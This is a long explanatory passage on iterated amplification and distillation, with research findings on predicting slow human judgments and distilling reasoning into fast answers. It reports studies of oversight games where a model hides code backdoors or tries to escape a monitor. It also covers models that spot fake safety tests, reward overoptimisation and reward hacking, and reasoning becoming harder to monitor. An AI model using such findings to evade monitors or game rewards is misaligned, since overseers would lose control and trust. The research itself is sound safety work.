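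Self-training also seems to make a model's existing good answers more likely rather than teach it new ones. Qi and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on a single attempt but barely changed the share of puzzles the model solved at least once in 32 attempts. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) describes an earlier finding of a "self-improvement reversal", in which first-attempt accuracy rises while variety and performance on unfamiliar problems fall. Iterated amplification, by contrast, needs a model that can answer new kinds of question after each round. Shin and colleagues' route planner managed this, but on problems the researchers had already split into parts.

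*LoOPSD* (2026) comes close to the basic cycle of slowing a model down and speeding it up again. It creates a slower teacher by running some of a model's layers more than once, trains the ordinary model to match this teacher, and then searches for a new teacher built from the trained model. Training ends when repeating layers no longer improves performance on a set of validation problems, or after a preset number of rounds. Iterated amplification could use a similar stopping rule, but only if the designer could tell whether an amplified verdict was better than the model's own. On tasks beyond human scale, the method itself is supposed to make that judgment possible.

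### Chains in which each model oversees the next

Repeated training can also fail because a weaker system does not notice that a stronger one is working against it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated this risk for chains in which each trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the next trusted overseer.

They treated each step as a game between an overseer and an opponent who tries to evade oversight. As in chess, each player has an Elo rating. If the overseer's rating in the game is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

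1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal players each win half the time, and an overseer with a rating 400 points lower wins one game in 11. The rating in a game also depends on general ability, which the researchers took from a public ranking of chatbots. In their model, the game rating stays flat until a player is able enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, then levels off once more ability no longer helps. They first checked this pattern on a simple counting game and then fitted straight or levelling lines to four games about oversight:

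- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them through discussion and votes.
- In Debate, a judge reads an argument between two models and decides which side is right.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects the program for it.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates the events and decides whether it escaped.

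A chain succeeds only if the overseer wins every step, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps makes each opponent easier to beat but creates more opportunities to fail. Suppose the final opponent is 400 points stronger than the first overseer in general ability, game ratings rise point for point with general ability, and the rules give overseers a 400-point advantage. A single step then succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 76% of the time and the whole chain 58%. With four, each succeeds 85% of the time but the whole chain only 52%. If the rules favour neither side, a single step is best and succeeds 9% of the time.

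For a 400-point gap in general ability and the best number of steps, Engels and colleagues estimated success rates of 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is only 1.7 percentage points higher than if the judge had chosen at random. The estimates fell as the gap grew.

Each stage in a chain of overseers relies on the one before it, as in a chain of distillations, so small risks add up as they do in the error recursion. But the probabilities in Engels and colleagues' games come from contests against a model told to evade oversight, while distillation errors usually involve no intent to do harm. The chain of overseers also fails if one game is lost, whereas a verdict can still be correct when a subanswer is wrong.

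Their model also leaves out amplification and distillation, the two halves of an iterated amplification round. The overseer works alone, although a team of assistants could make it stronger than the estimates assume. No model trains on the overseer's judgments, and an opponent who loses a game becomes the next trusted overseer. The researchers measured single games and multiplied the results as though the steps were independent. But if an overseer missed a particular kind of deception and approved a successor that also missed it, later steps would be more likely to fail in the same way.

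## How well have slow human judgments been predicted?

Christiano and colleagues' puzzles had exact answers, so the distillation error δ could become very small. People's considered judgments are much harder to predict, and iterated amplification depends on them from the first round, when the overseer still works alone. Ought and researchers at Oxford University therefore treated predicting slow judgments as a test of early distillation that they could run before anyone had built a working amplification step.

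Ought also wanted the predictions to be well calibrated, meaning that those given a probability of 80% should be right about 80% of the time. A calibrated model could detect unfamiliar questions and refer them to a person.

The main obstacle is the time it takes to collect labels, the answers a model trains on. At five hours each, 10,000 slow judgments would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. The researchers hoped to collect a few slow judgments and many fast ones, and to have the model learn when a fast judgment is a good substitute. *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans's slides on the project's pilot study, illustrates this with an imaginary judge called Alice. After 20 seconds, she gives Romney's claim about cutting his state's government a 50% chance of being true. She lowers this to 20% after five minutes and 0% after long research. She gives the claim that Obama will enforce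 Sharia law 0% from the start, so her fast judgment is enough for that claim.

### The 2018 experiment

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues asked people how likely various statements were to be true. Some were Fermi comparisons, which call for rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. Participants were not allowed to look anything up for these. The others were claims by American politicians and journalists that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already judged, and for these participants could search the web.

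Each person answered the same question three times, with more time to think before each new answer.

| | Fermi comparisons | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fast judgment | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Medium judgment | 60 seconds more | 90 seconds more |
| Slow judgment | 180 seconds more | 360 seconds more |
| Judgments collected | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| People | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |

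A slow judgment took at most eight minutes, and people could stop sooner. The participants were volunteers who wanted to get better at estimating probabilities. The researchers had tried paying online workers but struggled to find a payment scheme that discouraged both answering 50% every time and looking up the Fermi answers.

The models had to predict slow judgments that the researchers had held back. The error was the squared difference between the predicted and actual judgments, so predicting 60% for someone who said 90% gave an error of 0.3², or 0.09. To simulate a shortage of slow judgments, the researchers also hid many of those in the training data. When they hid the most, only 3% of the question-and-person pairs still had a slow judgment, which left fewer than 190 for the Fermi task.

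| Method | Political claims, all slow labels | Political claims, 3% of them | Fermi, all slow labels | Fermi, 3% of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on all answers to the question | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
| Collaborative filtering, matrix method | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Collaborative filtering, nearest neighbours | 0.127 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.134 |
| Collaborative filtering, neural network | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
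| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Average response, given the true answer | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| The true answer with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 |

Collaborative filtering, the technique behind many film recommendations, predicts a person's answer from the answers of people who have responded similarly in the past.

On political claims, the best method's squared error was only a tenth lower than that of always answering 50%, which means a typical miss of 35 percentage points instead of 37. On Fermi comparisons, the typical miss fell from 37 points to 31. Even this modest success would be hard to use in distillation, because the regression ignored the question's wording and who was answering. It used only answers that people had already given to the same question, but a distilled predictor has to handle questions that nobody has answered.

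The last two rows show the difference between predicting a judgment and predicting the truth. If someone gives a true statement a 60% chance, a prediction of 100% has an error of 0.16 and a prediction of 50% has an error of 0.01. A model that was given every answer and predicted that people would be certain of it therefore did much worse than one that always predicted 50%. A model that used the answers to predict people's average response to true or false statements did better, with an error of 0.112 on political claims. Evans and colleagues took this as a sign that a model with strong language and reasoning skills could improve on their methods. But even perfect knowledge of the facts removed only 18% of the error. On Fermi comparisons, the regression, when given all the slow labels, beat this model, probably because other people's answers also indicate how hard a question seems.

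### Why the test could not separate the methods

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground, partly because fast and slow judgments were too similar. On political claims, hiding 97% of the slow labels raised the best method's error only from 0.123 to 0.127. The models had learned little even from the full set, so this small increase is weak evidence that fast judgments are good substitutes for slow ones.

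The pilot had already shown signs of this problem. In Evans's slides, people judged 56% of political claims correctly in their quickest answers and 65% in their slowest. For Fermi comparisons, the figures were 59% and 79%. Most participants used much less time than they were allowed, and even the most accurate fifth stopped improving on political claims after about 200 seconds. Extra time also made people more confident. On political claims, the added confidence tended to increase their squared error against the truth, because squared error is larger for confident mistakes.

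The researchers also could not distinguish differences between people from noise, partly because half the participants answered five questions or fewer. When the researchers ranked people on half of their answers and checked the ranking on the other half, they could not rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally skilled. If they were, collaborative filtering had few differences in skill to learn from. The answers also carried little information, since people chose from 20 probabilities and typically gave 95% to 100% on easy questions and 50% to 55% on hard ones.

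The dataset also had too few questions to train the language models of 2018 well. Evans and colleagues tried several, which tended to memorise the small training set instead of learning what makes a question difficult. They suggested collecting millions of questions, mostly with fast judgments, or choosing a task where a model's earlier training on text would help more. For the other faults, they recommended tasks in which each bit of extra work improves the answer, more answers per person, and richer responses than a single probability.

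*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments*, a later set of slides about the study, gives a rough guess of two hours and $100 for an expert to assess one lecture, so 10,000 labels would cost a million dollars. One suggestion for future work is to record the steps people take as they deliberate, including their web searches, so that a model can learn more from each expensive judgment.

The experiment is better evidence about how to test distillation than about what models can learn. The methods' scores were close together, and nobody measured how much one person's slow judgment would vary if they made it again from scratch, so the lowest achievable error is unknown. The study also covers only the equivalent of a first round of iterated amplification. The participants had no AI assistants, and no later judgment depended on a model's prediction, so the results can't show whether errors would compound.

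### Forecasting one researcher's conclusions

*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes an experiment, inspired by iterated amplification, in which people predicted a researcher's judgments. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books, picked ten claims from a history of the industrial revolution. One was that Britain's legal climate had favoured industrialisation more than continental Europe's. She spent three minutes on each claim and recorded an initial estimate of its accuracy and how uncertain she was. Nineteen forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research.

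She researched eight of the ten claims, chosen at random after the forecasts were in. The forecasters did not know which claims she would check, so they had a reason to try hard on all of them. The same design could be used with a hundred claims even if she had time to research only ten, much as distillation uses a limited number of verdicts to predict answers to many more questions.

The organisers scored forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to Van Nostrand's eventual answer, so a perfect score is 0. The forecasters' combined prediction averaged about −0.5, roughly the score for giving 70% to something that then happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates scored about −4, roughly the score for giving it 5%. A group of online workers did about as badly. Unlike in the 2018 experiment, the fast judgments predicted the slow ones poorly, although the fast estimates may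 have scored badly mainly because they were too confident. Most of the forecasters' improvement came from the first two predictions on each claim, possibly because averaging just a few forecasts added enough uncertainty.

The comparison between the two groups is unreliable because the organisers added the online workers after the main experiment and did not tell them whose judgment they were predicting. The forecasters may also have influenced the conclusions they were predicting, because Van Nostrand read their sources and arguments, with the probabilities removed, before she researched the claims. Still, her judgments were fairly stable. The organisers found her highly consistent when she spent three more hours on each of two claims and reassessed the others a week later.

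The organisers estimated that a combined prediction from the 19 forecasters cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly. The experiment therefore shows that informed people can predict a careful researcher's conclusions on a few historical claims, but it doesn't show that they can do so quickly, as distillation requires.

### Can language models predict fact-checkers?

Language models now have the background knowledge that Evans and colleagues' methods lacked. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) returned to PolitiFact and asked each of 15 models to give the fact-checkers' verdicts on about 6,100 claims, using a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

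The metric was macro F1, which reaches 1 if every verdict is right and gives all six labels equal weight. Standard models that saw only the claim and its source scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Random guessing among six equally common labels would score about 0.17. The models could also answer that they lacked enough information, which lowered their scores. Models that reasoned before answering did little better, and web search improved scores moderately.

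Scores rose to as much as 0.90 when the models received summaries of PolitiFact's articles. But each summary included the verdict, so that result measures how well a model finds and copies a verdict, not how well it predicts one. DeVerna and colleagues also didn't train the models on the fact-checkers' judgments, as distillation would. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the low scores are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 could do.

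### Predicting peer reviewers' decisions

Evans and colleagues also tried to collect researchers' judgments of machine-learning papers, but too few volunteers took part. Conferences already produce such judgments. Three or four reviewers typically read a paper, its authors respond, and a senior reviewer weighs the assessments before the conference accepts or rejects it. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) trained models to predict that decision from the paper, without reviews or ratings. They used about 21,000 anonymised submissions to the ICLR conference, half of them accepted.

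| Predictor | Accuracy on ICLR papers |
|---|---|
| Always the same answer | 50% |
| Simple features, such as length and number of references | 61.1% |
| Best general-purpose model without this training | 65.6% |
| PaperScorer, from the text | 66.0% |
| PaperScorer, from images of the pages | 68.3% |

Chance plays a large part in acceptance decisions. In an experiment at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, two committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about 23% of them. From this, Konan and colleagues estimated that even an ideal predictor would be only about 80% accurate on a set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. By that rough standard, PaperScorer closes about 60% of the gap between random guessing (50%) and the best achievable accuracy (80%), and the simple features alone close 37%.

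Based on the same figures, a second committee would accept about 56% of the papers the first accepted and reject 84% of those the first rejected, for an average of 70%. PaperScorer's 68.3% is close to that, although the committees judged papers for a different conference.

PaperScorer was most accurate on the papers that reviewers had rated lowest or highest, and near chance on those in the middle. After a simple adjustment, its confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. On the one-third of papers where its confidence was at least 70%, it was right nearly 80% of the time. This is the kind of calibration that Ought hoped for, at least on papers similar to the training data. Models trained only on papers up to 2025 did poorly on those from 2026, so such a predictor needs new human verdicts as standards change.

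PaperScorer may also reach its predictions very differently from the way reviewers reach their judgments. When the researchers shrank all the pages of a paper into one small image, the underlying model could read only 30% of the text, down from about 80%, but accuracy fell only to 66.1%. Much of the prediction may therefore depend on layout and figures, though the researchers could not separate their effect from that of the words that remained readable. In the transit example, a predictor of this kind would often agree with the planners because good designs tend to come with professional drawings.

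Training the model to reason before deciding worked much worse, reaching at most 56.1% accuracy. Konan and colleagues suggest that a single noisy accept-or-reject result is too weak a signal for learning long chains of reasoning. Adding data helped more than using a larger model, at least between 3 billion and 14 billion parameters. PaperScorer had plenty of data because the conference's reviewers had already spent the time judging papers, but no institution routinely produces thousands of amplified verdicts.

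### Predicting professionals' preferences

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI systems with professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. Other professionals judged the results without being told who or what had produced them, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers also built an automated grader based on GPT-5 to predict these judgments.

The agreement score gives full credit when two graders make the same choice, none when they make opposite choices, and half when only one of them declares a tie. The automated grader agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time, and the professionals agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. A grader that always declared a tie would score at least 50%, so the automated grader closed at most about three-quarters of the gap between that baseline and human agreement.

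Agreement was lower when the grader judged work by capable OpenAI models, which are closely related to the grader. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models often favour their own responses. Such a bias would matter more in iterated amplification, where models related to the predictor also produce the subanswers. The grader could not use the internet, and the researchers left out 12 of the 220 tasks because it could not grade them reliably.

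The 68.3% accuracy and 65.7% agreement figures can't be converted directly into a value of δ. Both compare a predictor with human verdicts, and other judges would often have given different verdicts, so a predictor that had learned the typical verdict perfectly could still seem wrong much of the time. Treating the whole shortfall from 100% as error in the error recursion would make distillation look hopeless after two or three rounds. Averaging many people's verdicts on each test question would give a fairer estimate, but would require many more slow labels.

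### Wording and changes of mind

A high score can also reflect cues that have little to do with the substance of a judgment. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) rewrote 504 conference papers in cautious and confident styles while trying to keep the content the same. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words and the confident versions 0.8. Language models acting as reviewers consistently favoured the confident versions. An automated check found the cautious versions somewhat less consistent with the originals, so small changes in meaning may explain part of the effect.

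Human reviewers may share some of this preference, in which case a faithful predictor of their decisions should reproduce it.

Predicting how people change their minds is a more direct test of whether a model captures deliberation. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) describes a method that asks people, and models simulating people, the same questions before and after both receive the same balanced briefing, then compares the size and direction of the change in their answers. On questions about outgroups, people became more moderate after the briefing, while GPT-5.1 moved the opposite way. A model that fails in this way could predict people's first reactions well and still predict their slow judgments less accurately than assuming that nobody would change their mind.

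## How much of a slow deliberation fits into one fast answer?

People's slow judgments are expensive to collect, but a language model can make both fast and slow judgments, by answering a question at once or writing out its reasoning first. Researchers can therefore train a model to give its slow answers immediately and measure how much of the benefit of reasoning remains.

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried this with four slow methods. System 1 and System 2 are psychologists' names for automatic and deliberate thinking. The researchers compare the training to learning the drive to work, which takes thought on the first day but hardly any after enough repetitions.

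### Distilling a model's own reasoning

Llama-2-70B-chat was both the teacher and the student. The researchers ran a slow method on questions without using the correct answers, threw away the intermediate text and trained the model to give the final answer directly.

They used agreement to decide which answers to keep. For tasks with one short answer, they ran the slow method several times, kept the majority answer and dropped questions that had no majority. For comparisons of two responses, they ran the method again with the responses in the opposite order and kept only the pairs with the same winner both times.

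| Task | Slow method | Direct answers | Slow answers | Direct answers after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join the last letters of several words | Rephrase the question first | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Say whether a coin is still heads up after some flips | Rephrase the question first | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Answer trivia questions that contain a biased hint | Rewrite the question without the hint | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
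| Solve school maths problems | Reason step by step | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

On the last-letter task, the student was right more than twice as often as its teacher. Voting had filtered many random mistakes out of the training data, although the student reached 87.5% even without this filter. The slow method mattered too, because a student trained on the model's own direct answers, with the same filter, reached only 69.5%.

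Distillation failed on the maths problems, where the student scored 7.1%. Wrong answers in the training data can't explain a score this low, because about 57% of the 7,461 answers were correct. The student wrote 18 tokens per problem, compared with 270 for the step-by-step method. Taking a majority vote of ten direct answers hardly helped.

### A slow judge and its fast copy

The fourth method, Branch-Solve-Merge, is the closest to iterated amplification because it splits a judgment into parts, although no person directs the process. *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation* (Saha, Levy and colleagues, 2023) introduces the method, partly as a way to compare two chatbot responses. For a question about a trip to Hawaii, the model first lists criteria such as relevance and clarity, then scores both responses on each criterion separately, and finally combines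 the scores into a verdict.

Yu and colleagues ran this method on 19,672 pairs of responses from Open Assistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and distilled the verdicts that passed the order test. They tested the student on 273 other Open Assistant examples and on MT-Bench, a set of questions from eight subject areas. In the table, agreement is the share of verdicts that match people's votes, and inconsistency is the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the responses swap places.

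| Judge | Open Assistant: agreement | Inconsistency | Tokens | MT-Bench: agreement | Inconsistency | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, direct | 32.0% | 56.7% | 4 | 28.1% | 80.9% | 4 |
| Llama 2, step by step | 45.2% | 37.7% | 433 | 58.9% | 30.8% | 412 |
| Llama 2, Branch-Solve-Merge | 49.1% | 30.4% | 2,118 | 64.5% | 21.1% | 2,063 |
| Llama 2, distilled from Branch-Solve-Merge | 58.4% | 12.2% | 4 | 72.4% | 9.1% | 4 |
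| GPT-4, direct | 44.7% | 35.5% | 4 | 68.1% | 25.6% | 4 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 48.7% | 28.2% | 604 | 73.8% | 16.2% | 549 |

The distilled judge agreed with people more often than its teacher did, and wrote about one five-hundredth as much text. Part of the gain probably comes from training it only on verdicts that didn't depend on the order of the responses. In seven of MT-Bench's eight areas, training on the verdicts alone worked better than training on the verdicts and written evaluations together.

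Nobody reported how often the student gave the same verdict as Branch-Solve-Merge, so these results don't measure the student's fidelity. On Open Assistant, the student's agreement with people was 9.3 percentage points higher than Branch-Solve-Merge's, so the two must have given different verdicts at least 9.3% of the time. In the error recursion, this is a distillation error δ of at least 9.3%, even though the student's changes were improvements on balance.

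Another experiment suggests that a trained judge may not need to write out its reasoning. In *ALMA*, Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) trained judges on about 4,000 human ratings and found that scoring directly worked about as well as reasoning first. A direct judge also assigns a probability to every score from 0 to 10 in a single pass. If it gives 8 a 30% probability and 9 a 70% probability, the average is 8.7. Using these averages instead of whole numbers raised the judge's result on RewardBench, a test for judges, by 17 points. A judge that reasons first would have to write several chains of reasoning to get a similar average.

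Written reasoning may matter more when the verdict depends on which criteria the judge chooses. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge can apply a criterion rigorously and still reach the wrong verdict because it chose the wrong criterion. The researchers used people's short explanations of their preferences to train judges that reason before deciding. On subjective questions, these judges were 2 to 9 percentage points more accurate than judges trained only on whether the final verdict was right. The passages that named and defined criteria made up 16.7% of the text but 44.4% of the difference between student and teacher. A transit model trained only on verdicts would have to infer from the planners' choices whether they cared more about cost or coverage.

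### Training on answers or on reasoning

*NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad and colleagues, 2025) compared training a model on a teacher's final answers with training it on the teacher's full reasoning. The student had 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. The student correctly answered 29.0% of a set of difficult science questions before training, 34.0% after training on final answers, and 37.6% after training on full reasoning. Training on answers therefore produced 58% of the gain from training on full reasoning, with responses one twenty-seventh as long. But those responses averaged 321 tokens, long enough for a short explanation, so this did not test answering in a single step.

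In *Masked Self-Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026) trained a student model by on-policy distillation. The teacher was a copy of the student that could also see a written chain of reasoning, and they varied whether it saw some or all of that chain. The tasks were school maths and graph colouring, in which connected points in a network must get different colours.

| Model with 4 billion parameters | School maths | Tokens | Graph colouring | Tokens |
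|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 86% | 260 | 29% | 1,500 |
| Teacher, reasoning first | 94% | 2,300 | 92% | 6,000 |
| Student trained to skip all the reasoning | 92% | about 290 | 12% | 70 |

On graph colouring, students trained to skip 30% to 70% of the reasoning scored 4 to 5 points higher than the teacher and wrote between half and two-thirds as much text. They also did much better than students trained to skip all the reasoning. Ordinary training on finished colourings alone reached 88.7% on familiar kinds of graph but only 11.4% on harder ones.

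The success on school maths doesn't contradict Yu and colleagues' failure. A 290-token solution can include intermediate steps, whereas Yu and colleagues' student had only 18 tokens. Kalwar and colleagues' student was also a newer model that could already solve most of the problems without separate reasoning.

A student's size also affects how much it can learn from long reasoning. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten models on either long or short chains of reasoning for the same maths problems. Compared with short chains, long ones lowered the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 7.1 points but raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter model by 13.7. For a 3-billion-parameter model, a mixture of one long chain to four short ones worked better than either kind alone. A small model specialised in mathematics had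 less trouble with long chains, so the researchers suspect that missing knowledge is part of the problem. In iterated amplification, a stronger amplified process may therefore be a worse teacher for a small predictor unless the predictor grows too.

### How many steps fit into one pass

A language model produces each token in one pass through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes the whole input at once, but the layers run one after another, so the number of layers also sets a theoretical limit on how many steps can build on each other within a pass. Written reasoning avoids this limit because each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that current reasoning models use written chains extensively for this kind of step-by-step computation.

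One example is the task of applying a long list of rearrangements to five objects, one after another, and finding where each object ends up. A model that writes out its reasoning can record the new order after every step, while one that answers in a single pass has only a fixed number of layers, however long the list is.

Theorists state the limit precisely by comparing networks to circuits. A standard language model with fixed depth and limited precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits for these problems have a fixed number of layers, and their components can count how many of their inputs are on. Combining rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹, whose circuits may get deeper as the input gets longer. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no such model can combine lists of every length in one pass, however much it is trained.

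The argument therefore depends on the two classes being different. Complexity theorists generally expected this but had not proved it by 2024, when Zhiyuan Li and others published *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, which Yu and colleagues cite. Whether the classes differ is a separate question from whether P equals NP. A narrower limit needs no unproved assumption. A model of fixed depth that stores every number with a fixed number of digits can't tell in one pass whether an arbitrarily long list of coin flips contains an odd number of heads.

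Both limits apply to lists that can grow without end, so we can conclude little from them about a list of a particular length. A network could combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, needing only ten stages for 1,024 rearrangements. Some other problems, such as working out the output of an arbitrary logic circuit, have no known shortcut of this kind.

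Whether an overseer asks subquestions together or in sequence therefore affects how hard the verdict is to distill. The earlier transit tree had 1,111,111 human steps but only six levels of splitting. If the overseer asks all ten subquestions at once, the longest chain has about 13 stages: six rounds of splitting, one round of answers at the bottom and six rounds of combining. If each subquestion depends on the previous subanswer, the chain can run through the whole tree. Asking independent subquestions should make distillation easier, although a single pass would still have to replace over a million steps.

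The limit also applies only to work that depends on the question. For example, a model can learn the usual cost of a tunnel during training and use it in any later answer that needs it.

Better pretraining also lets models do more in one pass. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without writing anything down. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 is like choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Some architectural changes also help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which fits more steps into a pass by running layers repeatedly (draganover, 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*).

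Yu and colleagues' results with Llama 2 probably understate how much deliberation a late-2026 model could learn to skip. But Wang and colleagues expect better models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. An overseer in iterated amplification would have less to check if the assistants did more of their reasoning in a single pass.

### Shortcuts to the same verdict

A predictor doesn't have to repeat the deliberation if it can find a shortcut. The overseer in the earlier permutation puzzle worked out where element 1 ends up after 13 moves by halving the number of moves. But element 1 returns to its starting place after every five moves (1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 5 → 1), so 13 moves have the same result as three, and the answer is 2. Similarly, someone who wants to know whether a coin is still heads up can count the flips instead of following the coin.

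The theoretical limit rules out a one-pass shortcut only for the hardest problems, and it is unclear how many human judgments are that hard. The distilled judge is evidence that some are not, since it reached its verdicts without writing down any criteria or scores. It may still have computed them within its layers.

In an online discussion of iterated amplification, one participant asked how the method could predict a property of a molecule. An overseer who knows quantum mechanics might split the task into the steps of a simulation, but those steps could be much harder for a model to learn than the property itself. An overseer who doesn't know quantum mechanics would first have to split up the task of discovering quantum mechanics. Another participant replied that the aim is to find any structure that lets the model make the prediction, and that this doesn't require simulating the molecule.

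This reply works for distillation, but it leaves a problem for amplification. If the predictor can't learn the simulation steps, the next overseer who relies on them will get bad subanswers. The participants recognised that learning all the subtasks must not be much harder than learning the task itself. The full tree could solve the problem, perhaps with an enormous amount of computation, but with distillation between the levels, some branches would fail at steps the model can't learn.

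One suggestion was to let the overseer train a separate model on laboratory measurements and use it as a tool. This would supply good predictions without simulation, but only for questions with measurable answers, and the overseer would not know why the tool works. The participant who had defended shortcuts thought the amplified process would probably have to reproduce or check most of the work that a model does implicitly. If so, a shortcut would save time when the model answers, but somebody would still have to do much of the slow work to check it.

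### A student that still reasons for a while

A designer could also let the distilled predictor write some reasoning before it answers. This relaxes the limit on serial steps, but the extra text adds up from round to round.

Suppose an overseer consults k assistants who each write L tokens, and the student needs a share c of that text to reach the same verdict. The student then writes

c × k × L

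tokens, and the next overseer consults k copies of it. Answers stay the same length or get shorter only if c × k is at most 1. With ten subquestions, the student has to do without at least 90% of the text. The table applies this rule to the reductions in the experiments above. It is only a rough guide, because those students learned from a single model's reasoning and not from a team's.

| Experiment | Share of text left (c) | Length after one round, 3 subquestions | Length after one round, 10 subquestions |
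|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Branch-Solve-Merge judge | 0.2% | 0.006 × L | 0.02 × L |
| Training on final answers, science questions | 3.7% | 0.1 × L | 0.4 × L |
| Skipping all reasoning, school maths | 12.5% | 0.4 × L | 1.25 × L |
| Skipping part of the reasoning, graph colouring | 50–67% | 1.5–2 × L | 5–6.7 × L |

If answers became five times as long in every round, they would be 3,125 times as long after five rounds. This would bring back much of the exponential growth in computation that distillation was meant to remove. The designer could instead set a maximum length and accept some loss of accuracy. Partial distillation also helps under such a limit. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, Kalwar and colleagues' student that had learned to skip 30% of the reasoning solved about 80% of the graph-colouring problems, while its teacher solved fewer than half.

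Another option is to use long reasoning only for hard questions. Li, Emad and colleagues trained a student on full reasoning for only the 36% of training examples where DeepSeek-R1 and a model without long reasoning had disagreed. It learned only the final answers for the rest. The student scored 38.9% on the science questions when made to reason at length, slightly more than the student trained on full reasoning for every example. When the instructions let it adjust the length of its reasoning to the question, it scored 35.1% and wrote 2,033 tokens on average.

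The compute required depends on how often the overseer needs the extra accuracy. Training on the six-level transit tree took about 600,000 calls to the assistants. At the response lengths in this experiment, that many calls would use 193 million tokens with a student trained only on answers, 1.2 billion with the mixed student with adjustable length, and 4.5 billion with the mixed student reasoning at length every time.

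## Can a predictor be right on average and still unfaithful, and how would anyone find out?

A designer who knows that a predictor's distillation error δ is 0.1% still doesn't know which questions the predictor gets wrong. The errors may be scattered over small matters, or they may all be about the one transit design that would flood. A predictor with a low average error can still make dangerous errors for at least four reasons. Training may never have covered the relevant questions. The predictor may have learned to satisfy a flawed reward, or it may predict well for reasons unrelated to the overseer's aims. Someone may also give it an input that corrupts it.

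### Questions that training never punished

Training reduces the average error on the questions in the data, so it does little to correct answers to questions that aren't in the data. Suppose one transit question in 100,000 concerns building under a flood plain, and a predictor trains on 10,000 verdicts. The training data then has a 90% chance of containing no such question. The predictor could get every flood-plain question wrong and add only 0.001% to δ. Training on the full transit tree involves about 600,000 calls to the assistants, so about six subanswers would still be wrong for this reason.

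A designer can't always fix this by adding the missing questions. *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes a problem it calls "generalization without room for mistakes". An AI has to reject catastrophically dangerous options, but nobody can safely test whether it will by offering it a real one. A tester can offer a fake one, but a capable model may detect that it's fake.

In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach would fail. A commenter on his announcement, *Prize for probable problems*, objected that alignment depends heavily on decisions in extreme situations, which are hard to test, so even the first round might not preserve it. Christiano replied that a predictor will handle unusual questions in ways that worked in training. He mainly wanted it to stay corrigible, which roughly means that it keeps trying to help and leaves the user in control. He thought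 corrigibility was probably easy enough to learn. He also suspected that special training could prevent catastrophic failures on unfamiliar questions, but he was less confident of that.

Average performance can improve while a particular failure becomes more common. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that robots trained with a learned visual reward succeeded at their tasks more often but also made one kind of error more often. The researchers detected both changes by measuring them from the simulator's record, independently of the reward.

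### A reward pushed until it breaks

A predictor that trains on a learned reward can fail in another way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The researchers trained proxy reward models on the gold model's judgments and then optimised a language model against a proxy. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. One way to optimise is to draw n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. For this method, the gold score followed the curve

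d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2 and is back where it started at d = 4. More optimisation then makes the model worse than it was before training.

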